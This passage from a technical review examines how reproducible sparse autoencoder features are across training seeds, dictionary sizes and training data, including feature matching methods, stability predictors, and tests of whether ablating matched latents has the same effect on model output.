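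Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked nearly as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the original. Unstable latents must therefore point in systematically different directions from other latents, and the difference must be similar across runs.

### A synthetic test of the subspace account

To check that a shared region can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the reappearance probability for the 20 in the plane was about 0.25. Placing 20 features in one plane also breaks the spark condition.

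However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the reappearance probability of 0.25. In a plane, the cut-off of 0.7 accepts about a quarter of all directions, so a single randomly placed latent would match a given direction with a probability of about 0.25. If another SAE had 20 latents scattered at random around the plane, the chance that none matched would be only about 0.3%. The SAEs' latents for this group must therefore have bunched together, pointed partly out of the plane, or both.

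Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that the data still contained information about the 20 features. They selected activations where exactly one unstable latent was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's decoder direction. If the SAE had reconstructed everything else correctly, the result should be close to one of the true features. Clustering these vectors gave directions substantially closer to the true features than the SAE's own.

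In this test, the SAE failed to separate individual features that were at least partly recoverable. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, the data gave no reason to prefer either dictionary. The clustering method is not yet practical because it relies on knowing how many features the plane contains. Putting the improved directions back into the SAE and retraining the encoder did not raise explained variance.

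The synthetic test shows that a crowded, low-dimensional group of features can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues say that it does not prove that all unstable latents in language models arise this way.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Estimating reappearance probabilities directly means training many SAEs. Lim and colleagues asked whether one SAE contains enough information to predict which of its latents would recur. They calculated six statistics for each latent:

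- how often it fires
- its average activation when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias, which affects how easily it fires
- its crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest in the same dictionary

A simple classifier using all six predictors reached an AUROC of 0.869 on Pythia 70M with k = 64. Crowding was the best single predictor at 0.816, followed by the effect on reconstruction at 0.802 and average activation at 0.780. The test was easier than predicting recurrence for the whole dictionary, because it left out latents that matched in only one of the two other SAEs. But the result does not seem to depend on the small number of seeds. In a separate experiment, labels based on five seeds instead of three raised the score for crowding alone from 0.812 to 0.857.

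The classifier also worked on models it was not trained on. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, at most 0.012 below classifiers trained on those models' own latents. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's own latents, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, because the effect on reconstruction varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the other statistics. They suspect that this is partly due to the first token of each text, whose activation vector in GPT-2 is 34 times as long as the median. The classifier transferred less well across training time, scoring 0.697 when trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens and applied at 1 billion.

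### Why crowded latents recur

Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for runs to choose different directions. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions represent important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents, whereas isolated latents are more often accidents of initialization.

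Alternatively, crowding may predict loose matches rather than recurring features. If both dictionaries have many latents in the same region, a latent could pass the cut-off by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart.

In the first of two checks, Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which kept the spacing between its latents but destroyed any correspondence with the original. No pair now reached 0.7, so they labelled the closest pairs as stable, keeping the proportion the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, so it does not automatically produce matches. But the rotation also moved the crowded regions apart, so this check cannot rule out loose matches within a region that both dictionaries share.

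The second check addresses this problem by comparing when latents fire, and it gives good evidence that the matches are mostly real. As the previous section described, stable latents generally fired on the same tokens as their best matches. The activation correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. If crowded latents were matching the wrong neighbours, the correlation should have been lowest in the most crowded regions. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 for a match also barely changed the classifier's score.

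The result may be compatible with the subspace account, even though latents that occupy fewer dimensions might be expected to be more crowded. If the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment pointed in random directions within a 500-dimensional space, each would typically have a cosine below 0.2 with its nearest neighbour, so they would not be crowded. Stable latents could cover more dimensions overall and still form tight local clusters.

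The crowding result counts against one version of the account, in which most unstable latents are packed into small planes like the one in the synthetic test. Twenty latents in a plane would have very close neighbours, but Lim and colleagues found that unstable latents are usually isolated. A large region with thinly scattered latents fits both sets of results better. Measuring both crowding and subspace overlap on the same SAEs would test this more directly, but neither group did so.

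## Changing the dictionary's size or its training data

A larger dictionary trained on the same model keeps many of a smaller one's features, splits or recombines others, and adds some new ones. Researchers disagree about whether dictionaries would eventually settle on a fixed set of features as they grow. In one comparison, changing the training text altered the dictionary more than changing the random seed did.

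### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only produces feature splitting, making finer distinctions within what a smaller one already represents. Using a method they call SAE stitching, they added one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE and checked whether the reconstruction error fell or rose. If it fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed, and they call such latents novel.

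If adding a latent from the larger SAE raised the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was already representing the same information. Leask and colleagues call such latents reconstruction latents. For example, suppose an activation equals 2d, where d is a unit vector, and both SAEs have a latent that contributes exactly 2d. The stitched reconstruction is then 4d, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. Leask and colleagues therefore have to remove a reconstruction latent's counterparts from the smaller SAE before adding it.

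Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they used decoder cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a latent from the larger SAE tended to reduce the error if its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7, and to increase it if the cosine was above 0.7. They linked all pairs above this cut-off and swapped each linked group as a unit. They moved in small steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents, those below the cut-off, and then swapping the groups.

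Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close neighbour in the smallest SAE. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When it fired, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

A dictionary of 768 latents is unsurprisingly incomplete. The result for Google's Gemma Scope SAEs is more relevant to matching. Adding a latent from the 32,768-latent dictionary to the 16,384-latent one tended to increase the error if its cosine similarity with a latent already there was above about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore count some features as missing from the smaller dictionary even though that dictionary at least partly represents them.

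### Latents that break into parts

Splitting links one latent in a small dictionary to several in a large one. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where a single latent in the larger dictionary was close to several in the smaller one. They think the larger SAE had combined features. For example, representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, so that only one is active. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although the nine latents carry no more information than the six.

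A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of a first, to look for latents that combine several concepts. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

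These parts carry information about the original latents. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well.

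They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in large ones can often be broken into simpler ones, so no size gives a canonical list. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence against atomic features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a direction specific to Einstein could exist alongside the shared ones. As the GPT-2 SAEs grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 latents, the average number active per token rose only from 35 to 44. Using so few latents at once favors packing several features into one latent, which might be unnecessary if more could be active.

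### Features that persist across sizes

Under the recovery principle, a small dictionary should already contain some of the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. They embedded about 90 million texts with each of two models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised k from 32 for the smallest sizes to 128 for the two largest.

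In this study, a direction is persistent if it has a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching latents by activation correlation instead gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from a different seed, which helps separate the effect of size from that of the seed:

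| Latents | Matched in a same-size dictionary with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

With 512 latents, nearly every feature recurs when only the seed changes, but about four in ten are missing from at least one larger dictionary. Many of these features are reproducible but specific to that size, so agreement between seeds is poor evidence that a feature is atomic. With 32,768 latents, changing the size loses only slightly more features than changing the seed. However, the test was stricter for the smallest dictionary, whose features had to appear in all eight larger ones, than for the one with 32,768 latents, whose features had to appear in only two.

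Prevalence predicted persistence well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Firing frequency was a much weaker predictor of recurrence across seeds in the language models that Lim and colleagues studied. Prevalence differs from firing frequency because Peng and colleagues counted a latent as active only when it exceeded the dictionary's median positive activation, so latents that fire often but weakly have low prevalence. Dead latents don't explain the gap between the two results, because Peng and colleagues' AUROC stayed at about 0.79 or higher when latents that never passed the median were excluded.

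### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues also looked for known hierarchies: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, they found the single latent that best identified its members in half the data and tested it on the other half. On average, the best latents at every level of all three hierarchies came from the two largest dictionaries, though larger dictionaries also offer more candidates to choose from. No dictionary could reliably identify a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question such as "what continent is Paris in".

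Some broad features vanished at intermediate sizes and came back. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the best latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini dictionaries:

| Latents | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, other latents fired in place of the "a" latent on most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their decoder directions were mixtures, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. The "ab" latent's direction, for instance, was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the "a" latent fired on nearly all the words again, and the two-letter beginnings had their own latents.

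The return of "a" is not clear evidence that size alone reverses splitting, because k also changed, from 32 at 2,048 latents to 128 at 131,072. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. This result supports their explanation of molecules, and they suggest that splitting may mainly result from too tight a sparsity limit.

A higher k that keeps broad features whole can also make a dictionary less reproducible, so raising k everywhere is not an obvious remedy. When k was raised to 128, the share of persistent directions in the Gemini dictionaries fell from 59% to 43% with 512 latents and from 73% to 59% with 4,096. TopK SAEs trained on language models also agree less across seeds as k grows.

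The molecular account also suggests another reading of the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues describe a large dictionary's latents as combinations of a small one's, and Peng and colleagues describe the reverse. The algebra alone can't show which set is more basic. One clue is whether related latents still share a component. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between decoder directions fell from 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072, which leaves almost no shared component to factor out. If this pattern holds beyond word beginnings, a meta-SAE trained on the largest dictionary should do much worse than it did on GPT-2.

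Peng and colleagues did not test a language model's intermediate layers, and they name the residual stream as a natural next step. An embedding summarizes a finished text, whereas a residual stream vector belongs to one token and also carries information the model uses to predict the next one. The SAEs' training texts were also the datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, so they matched that model unusually closely.

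### Changing the training text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), a study posted on the AI Alignment Forum, varied one training choice at a time for SAEs on GPT-2. Its author trained 73 SAEs, mostly TopK, and compared them at layer 8 by nearest-neighbour matching of decoder directions. These are the shares of latents with a match when two SAEs differed in one respect:

| What differed | Share matched |
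|---|---|
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Number of active latents (k) | 33–56% |
| SAE type | 43–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 71–83% |

The training text had the largest effect in this table. The lowest shares, from 6% to 15%, all involved TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. An SAE trained on those stories is unlikely to learn latents for legal citations or program code. But SAEs trained on the Pile shared only 29% of their latents with SAEs trained on RedPajama, even though both datasets are broad mixtures of web pages, books and code.

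Of the latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary, 78–89% had a match in a 12,288-latent dictionary, but only 22–26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller. In the embedding experiments, too, most of the smaller dictionary's features recurred in the larger one.

The study used one small model and only two seeds, and it allowed several latents to match the same latent, which tends to raise the match rates. The SAEs may also not have finished training. In a comment, the author mentions a match of only about 70% between an SAE at 100 million tokens and at 400 million. Undertrained SAEs could exaggerate the effect of the text, because each would still depend heavily on the particular examples in its training data. The author also found that SAEs reconstructed activations from other datasets reasonably well, so a low match did not mean that an SAE worked only on its own kind of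 text.

Peng and colleagues found more agreement in embedding models. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: the full set, two groups of datasets split by whether they drew on Wikipedia, and two random groups of datasets. When the collection changed, between 26% and 59% of directions had a match. Matching by activation correlation gave a range of 22–61%, so the unmatched latents were not simply firing on the same texts with slightly different directions.

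The full set contains all the texts in the smaller collections, which makes some of these comparisons easier than others. The lower shares still suggest that changing the text makes latents less likely to recur. With the same text and a new seed, 87% of latents recurred in dictionaries of 4,096 latents and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768, so the share at 16,384 is probably between those figures.

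As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of those directions matched between collections, and the median was 1%, so similar data do not automatically produce matching directions. But this is a weak baseline, because when data vary almost equally along two principal components, a small change in the data can rotate both.

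Latents common in both collections were much more likely to match, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, as the recovery principle predicts. This suggests that when a latent fails to match, the feature may just be rare in one of the collections.

Training text can also affect how well SAEs agree when only the seed changes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that text unfamiliar to the model makes SAEs less stable. They had each model generate text from only a start marker, then trained two SAEs on that text from different seeds. For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents, compared with 22% when trained on either of two instruction-and-answer datasets and 13% on a third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, the overlap was 61% on FLAN and 71% on every other dataset.

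Across five models, SAEs trained on web text from the Pile or FineWeb agreed about as well as those trained on the model's own text, and usually slightly better. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Instruction datasets are also narrower than web text, so the low agreement on FLAN could come from its lack of variety rather than its unfamiliarity. Each share comes from a single pair of seeds, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

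### Training on less data

Ghosh and colleagues kept the source of the text fixed and varied how much of it the SAE saw. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner in both matchings | BatchTopK, strictly shared | ReLU, same partner in both matchings | ReLU, strictly shared |
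|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved far less over the same range, because it was already good. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The score is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 80 scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after 500 million. It lost about 60% more predictive ability at 5 million tokens than at 500 million, but that difference is still small compared with the rise in shared latents from 2% to 29%.

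The gap between 67% and 2% in the first row arises because a latent can have the same partner in both matchings without being very similar to it. The choice of partner depends on which candidate is closest, subject to the one-to-one rule, and not on how close it is. Suppose a latent's cosines with three candidates are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05 for the decoder directions and 0.35, 0.08 and 0.02 for the encoder directions. Both matchings will normally choose the first candidate, but the pair falls far short of 0.7 on both. This seems to have been typical at 5 million tokens, where the average decoder cosine between matched latents was 0.454, high enough to beat any unrelated candidate easily.

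Many of the pairs were even less similar in Qwen3-8B. At 5 million tokens, 66% of BatchTopK latents had the same partner in both matchings, but only about half of these (34% of all latents) also had both cosines above 0.3.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the data itself. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps the same and used each selected activation only once. But with batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be literally true. If the smaller runs also had fewer steps, their latents may have moved less from their starting directions, and the results combine the effects of less data and less training.

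The reference is also a single SAE, and another 500-million-token run from a different seed might share well under 100% of its latents. The 29% shared at 50 million tokens could therefore be closer to the highest achievable agreement than it looks. However, if the SAEs started from the same weights, latents that never fired may have inflated the ReLU shares.

More data did not make the latents' descriptions much more accurate either. For the same BatchTopK SAE with k = 80, the average interpretability score was 0.815 after 5 million tokens and 0.821 after 500 million. With k = 160, it rose from 0.758 to 0.800. A researcher who checked only reconstruction and the accuracy of descriptions could easily stop training long before individual latents stabilized.

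## Whether removing matched features has the same effect

Researchers often ablate, or remove, a feature from a model to learn what it does. If a feature belongs to the model and not just to one SAE, removing its match from an SAE trained with a different seed should change the model's output in the same way. In tests on two vision models, this held for 12% to 70% of matched pairs.

### Same direction, different activity

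Removing a latent subtracts its coefficient times its decoder direction from each activation. Decoder cosine similarity doesn't depend on the coefficients, so even if two latents match perfectly by this measure, removing one can affect activations on different inputs than removing the other.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a latent can match a feature's direction but never fire when the feature is present. The experiments used a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if a latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 had such a latent, some with cosines of almost exactly 1.

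Part of the cause is that absolute cosine ignores sign, a problem that also affects PW-MCC. A latent can have an absolute cosine of 1 with a feature in the opposite direction but never fire for it. In five pairs of opposite features, Bal found that removing the latent had no effect on a feature, even though adding or subtracting the latent's direction by hand could still control that feature. Signed cosines would avoid this problem, but they would not help with the other cause, which was that other latents in the degraded SAE often filled the k active places instead of the right one.

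Coefficients are also harder to recover than directions in SAEs that work well. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic data with 3,072 known features in 768 dimensions. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones was only 0.83. When they kept the decoder and computed the best coefficients for each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder.

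Some evidence suggests the same gap exists between seeds. In ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found that matched latents often fired at similar rates, but not always. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that longer training makes decoder directions agree more closely, while agreement in activations and function lags behind.

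### Li's output test

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li directly compares the effects of removing matched latents. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, or token, refined by successive layers. For each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs on one layer and paired their latents by Hungarian matching on decoder cosines, as Paulo and Belrose did. Unlike in the main language-model studies, the seed determined the order of the training data as well as the starting weights.

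The test has three steps:

1. Subtract one latent's contribution from every token at the chosen layer, run the later layers, and record the change in the encoder's output, δ.
2. Return to the original activations and do the same with the latent's match, using the second SAE's own coefficients. This gives a second change, δ′.
3. Compare the two changes over 500 images that neither SAE was trained on.

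The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. The difference between the two changes can then be at most half the size of the first change. A match whose removal does nothing scores 1. One with an effect in the right direction but at half the size scores exactly 0.25 and just passes. Because the test leaves the rest of the activation untouched, the SAEs' reconstruction errors never enter the model.

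The score depends on which latent is treated as the original. If the match's effect is 1.6 times as large as the original's but otherwise identical, the error is 0.36 and the pair fails. If the two latents swap roles, the error is 0.14 and the pair passes.

Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and tested each one against its match in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting:

| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
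|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The fourth column counts close matches, which are pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. None of the other 3,814 pairs passed. High cosines were therefore necessary in these settings but not sufficient, since 59%, 79% and 89% of the close matches passed. The last column varies widely mostly because the number of latents with a close match varied.

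The 12% at layer 6 may be due more to the SAEs than to the layer. Li used the same sparsity penalty everywhere, and at layer 6 it left an average of 552 latents active per token in a 768-dimensional space, which is hardly sparse. Language-model SAEs also agree less when more latents are active. A larger dictionary lowered the pass rate too. In the setting Li used to develop the test (DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents), 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% when the dictionary was half as large.

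Changing the bound from 0.25 changes the share of pairs that pass but not the order of the settings. At DINOv2's layer 6, 7.5% of pairs passed with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. At layer 11 with the smaller dictionary, the shares were 61.1% and 74.9%.

### Controls and repeated passes

Almost no pairs passed in Li's controls. In one control, the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random while its encoder trained, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. In another, Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. For two of the three settings, Li also trained SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

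These controls are fairly easy to beat, because random or shuffled partners rarely point in similar directions. In a sanity check that is more informative about decoder cosines, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder directions among the latents but left the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its partner in the copy, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

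The same latents tended to pass repeatedly. Of the 640 latents sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. At DINOv2's layer 6, 8% of the latents passed all four times, whereas only about one in 5,000 would have if every latent had the same 12% chance of passing each time. On most of the SAEs, the latents that passed all four times also reconstructed more variance than random sets of the same size, which agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents account for most of the reconstruction.

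A latent might fail the test because the other SAE splits its feature among several latents. To check this, Li replaced the single match with a combination of up to eight latents, and then with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents. Almost exactly as many pairs passed with the combinations as with single matches. With the weighted sums, 345, 1,104 and 1,852 pairs passed, only slightly more than the 304, 1,057 and 1,790 with single matches. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures.

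However, this result is compatible with the idea that two SAEs can describe the same region with different directions. In the earlier plane example, SAE A had a latent along (1, 0), and SAE B had latents along (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing A's latent changes activations only horizontally. A fixed weighted sum of B's contributions can do the same only if their vertical parts cancel on every token, which requires the two latents to fire in a constant ratio. If their strengths vary separately, no fixed weights work, even though both SAEs span the same plane. Removing the whole group of latents from each SAE would test this idea better.

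### Predicting the result at the edited layer

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers for every removal. Li therefore also computed the same error at the edited layer, using what each latent adds to the activations there instead of its effect on the output. Because decoder directions have length one, this layer error simplifies to

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine and ρ is the cosine between the two latents' coefficients over all tokens (the uncentred version of activation correlation). The ratio r compares the overall size of the match's coefficients with that of the original's.

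Suppose two latents are equally strong, so r = 1, and have a decoder cosine of 0.95. If their coefficients have a cosine of 0.6, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86, far above the bound of 0.25. If the coefficients have a cosine of 0.95, the error is about 0.20, so the pair passes.

By the same formula, the usual decoder cosine cut-off of 0.7 is lenient, because two latents at that cut-off have a layer error of 0.6 even if their coefficients are identical. For any c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.866. If ρ is 0.90, about the median that Lim and colleagues found for stable latents in language models, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.96. Many latents that count as stable could therefore fail this rule even though they fire on mostly the same tokens.

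Li compared the layer rule, which predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25, with a rule based only on cosines. The cosine rule required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, thresholds Li had fitted in the development setting. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs. Its last row shows how many pairs had different results on the two halves of the images in the output test itself.

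| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Output test, halves disagree | 28 | 41 | 46 |

The layer rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, which is about as well as it could do given the noise in the output test. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on a second sample of latents, making 32 to 38 errors per setting compared with 58 to 63. At DINOv2's layer 6, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds.

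The layer rule may work less well in deep language models. Both encoders have 12 layers, so an edit at layer 11 passes through only one more. The rank correlation between layer error and output error was 0.98 for the two layer-11 settings and 0.86 at layer 6, where six layers follow. Later layers can also amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the discrepancy persisted on new images. Li recommends screening pairs with the layer rule and reserving the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

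### Optimal transport and replacement tests

Another way to test a match is to replace one latent with the other, instead of removing each in turn. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) used replacement to evaluate matches between layers of one language model. They argue that decoder directions are a poor basis for comparing distant layers because each SAE learned to reconstruct different activations.

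The method represents a latent by the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by the strength of firing. Each token is a point in activation space, placed at its position in one of the two layers. The distance between two latents is the least total work needed to move one weighted set of points onto the other, where work is weight times distance moved. For example, suppose two latents each put half their weight on the same point and the other half on points that are 2 units apart. The shared half stays in place and the other half moves 2 units, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

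For the replacement test, which follows the evaluation of SAE Match by Balagansky and colleagues, they put matched latents from one layer into the SAE reconstruction of another. They then measured the language model's prediction loss and the variance that the reconstruction captured. They also had a language model describe both latents in 100 pairs and judge whether the descriptions were similar. These are the results for neighbouring layers:

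| Matching method | GPT-2, similar descriptions | GPT-2, loss | Gemma 2 2B, similar descriptions | Gemma 2 2B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 68.2% | 3.775 | 58.6% | 2.7478 |
| Nearest decoder cosine | 66.2% | 3.774 | 20.4% | 2.7477 |
| SAE Match | 55.6% | 3.776 | 17.2% | 2.7478 |

Optimal transport found almost three times as many pairs with similar descriptions in Gemma 2 2B as the decoder methods did, but the losses were practically identical. Cao and colleagues take the competitive losses as evidence that their matches have similar functions. The test seems too insensitive to show this, since methods with much worse matches by description did just as well. A likely reason is that replacing a latent changes the reconstruction only by the difference between the old and new contributions, which is tiny for a weak or rare latent even if the match is poor. Li's error avoids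 this problem by dividing by the size of the latent's own effect.

The digit-addition experiment gives better evidence that the method can distinguish related functions. Cao and colleagues recorded how latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B responded to all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers. For example, a latent for "the first number is 5" should fire on one row of the resulting grid. Volunteers compared these grids without knowing which method had produced each match, and they ranked the optimal-transport matches well above those from the other methods.

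None of these experiments compares SAEs trained with different seeds. When a latent in layer 5 has no good match in layer 11, the model may have transformed the feature along the way, which can't happen between two SAEs on the same layer. Cao and colleagues prove that small changes in a latent's weighted set of points cause only small changes in its distances. They mention SAE retraining as one source of such changes, but the proof doesn't show that retraining changes a latent only slightly.

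Transport distance could also overstate how well latents from different seeds match. Suppose two SAEs each have a latent for "Paris", but the two latents fire on different sentences with very similar activations. The transport distance between the two sets of points would be small, so the latents would look like a good match. But they never fire together, so ρ is 0, and if they are equally strong, their layer error is 2, eight times Li's bound.

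## Training methods meant to make dictionaries reproducible

Several groups have changed SAE training so that separate runs learn more of the same features. Most report higher agreement between runs, but part of the gain often comes from shared starting weights, fewer live latents or fewer dead ones. Researchers disagree about whether reproducibility is worth pursuing.

### Should dictionaries agree?

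Song and colleagues argue that consistency across runs should be an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If a second run gives a different dictionary, other researchers can't easily replicate a finding about a particular latent. They also have to interpret thousands of latents again for every new SAE instead of reusing the old labels. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and its descriptions. Outsiders can't check the descriptions against the data, so recurrence is one of the few signs that a feature is not an accident of one run. Song and colleagues add that people who use latents for steering, unlearning and bias removal already assume that they are stable and well defined.

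Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less across training runs, and that many latents that appeared in only one run were still interpretable. They regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and think researchers should look for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which they can then divide further. On this view, two dictionaries could differ without either being wrong.

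These positions are partly compatible. A researcher might want consistent dictionaries for convenience without believing they list the model's true features. Researchers can get some of that convenience without reproducible training, because labels also carry over if everyone uses the same published SAE. The claim that recurrence makes a feature more credible is harder to defend, since it depends on why the runs agree.

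### Mutual feature regularization

The most direct way to make SAEs agree is to penalize them for differing. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs side by side and added this term to their loss:

α · average over all pairs (A, B) of [1 − MMCS(A, B)]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity between two dictionaries. Any SAE that had too many inactive latents early in training was also restarted.

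They did this because of a result on synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a latent matched one in a second SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature (correlation 0.625).

The GPT-2 experiment used five SAEs with k between 6 and 30. At k = 6, the method lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132, or 17.5%. (The paper reports 21% because it divides by the lower number.) At k = 30, the error rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114, or about 9%. These SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens and were poor with or without the method. Replacing the real activations with their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.12 to between 9.4 and 10.8. The results are therefore weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

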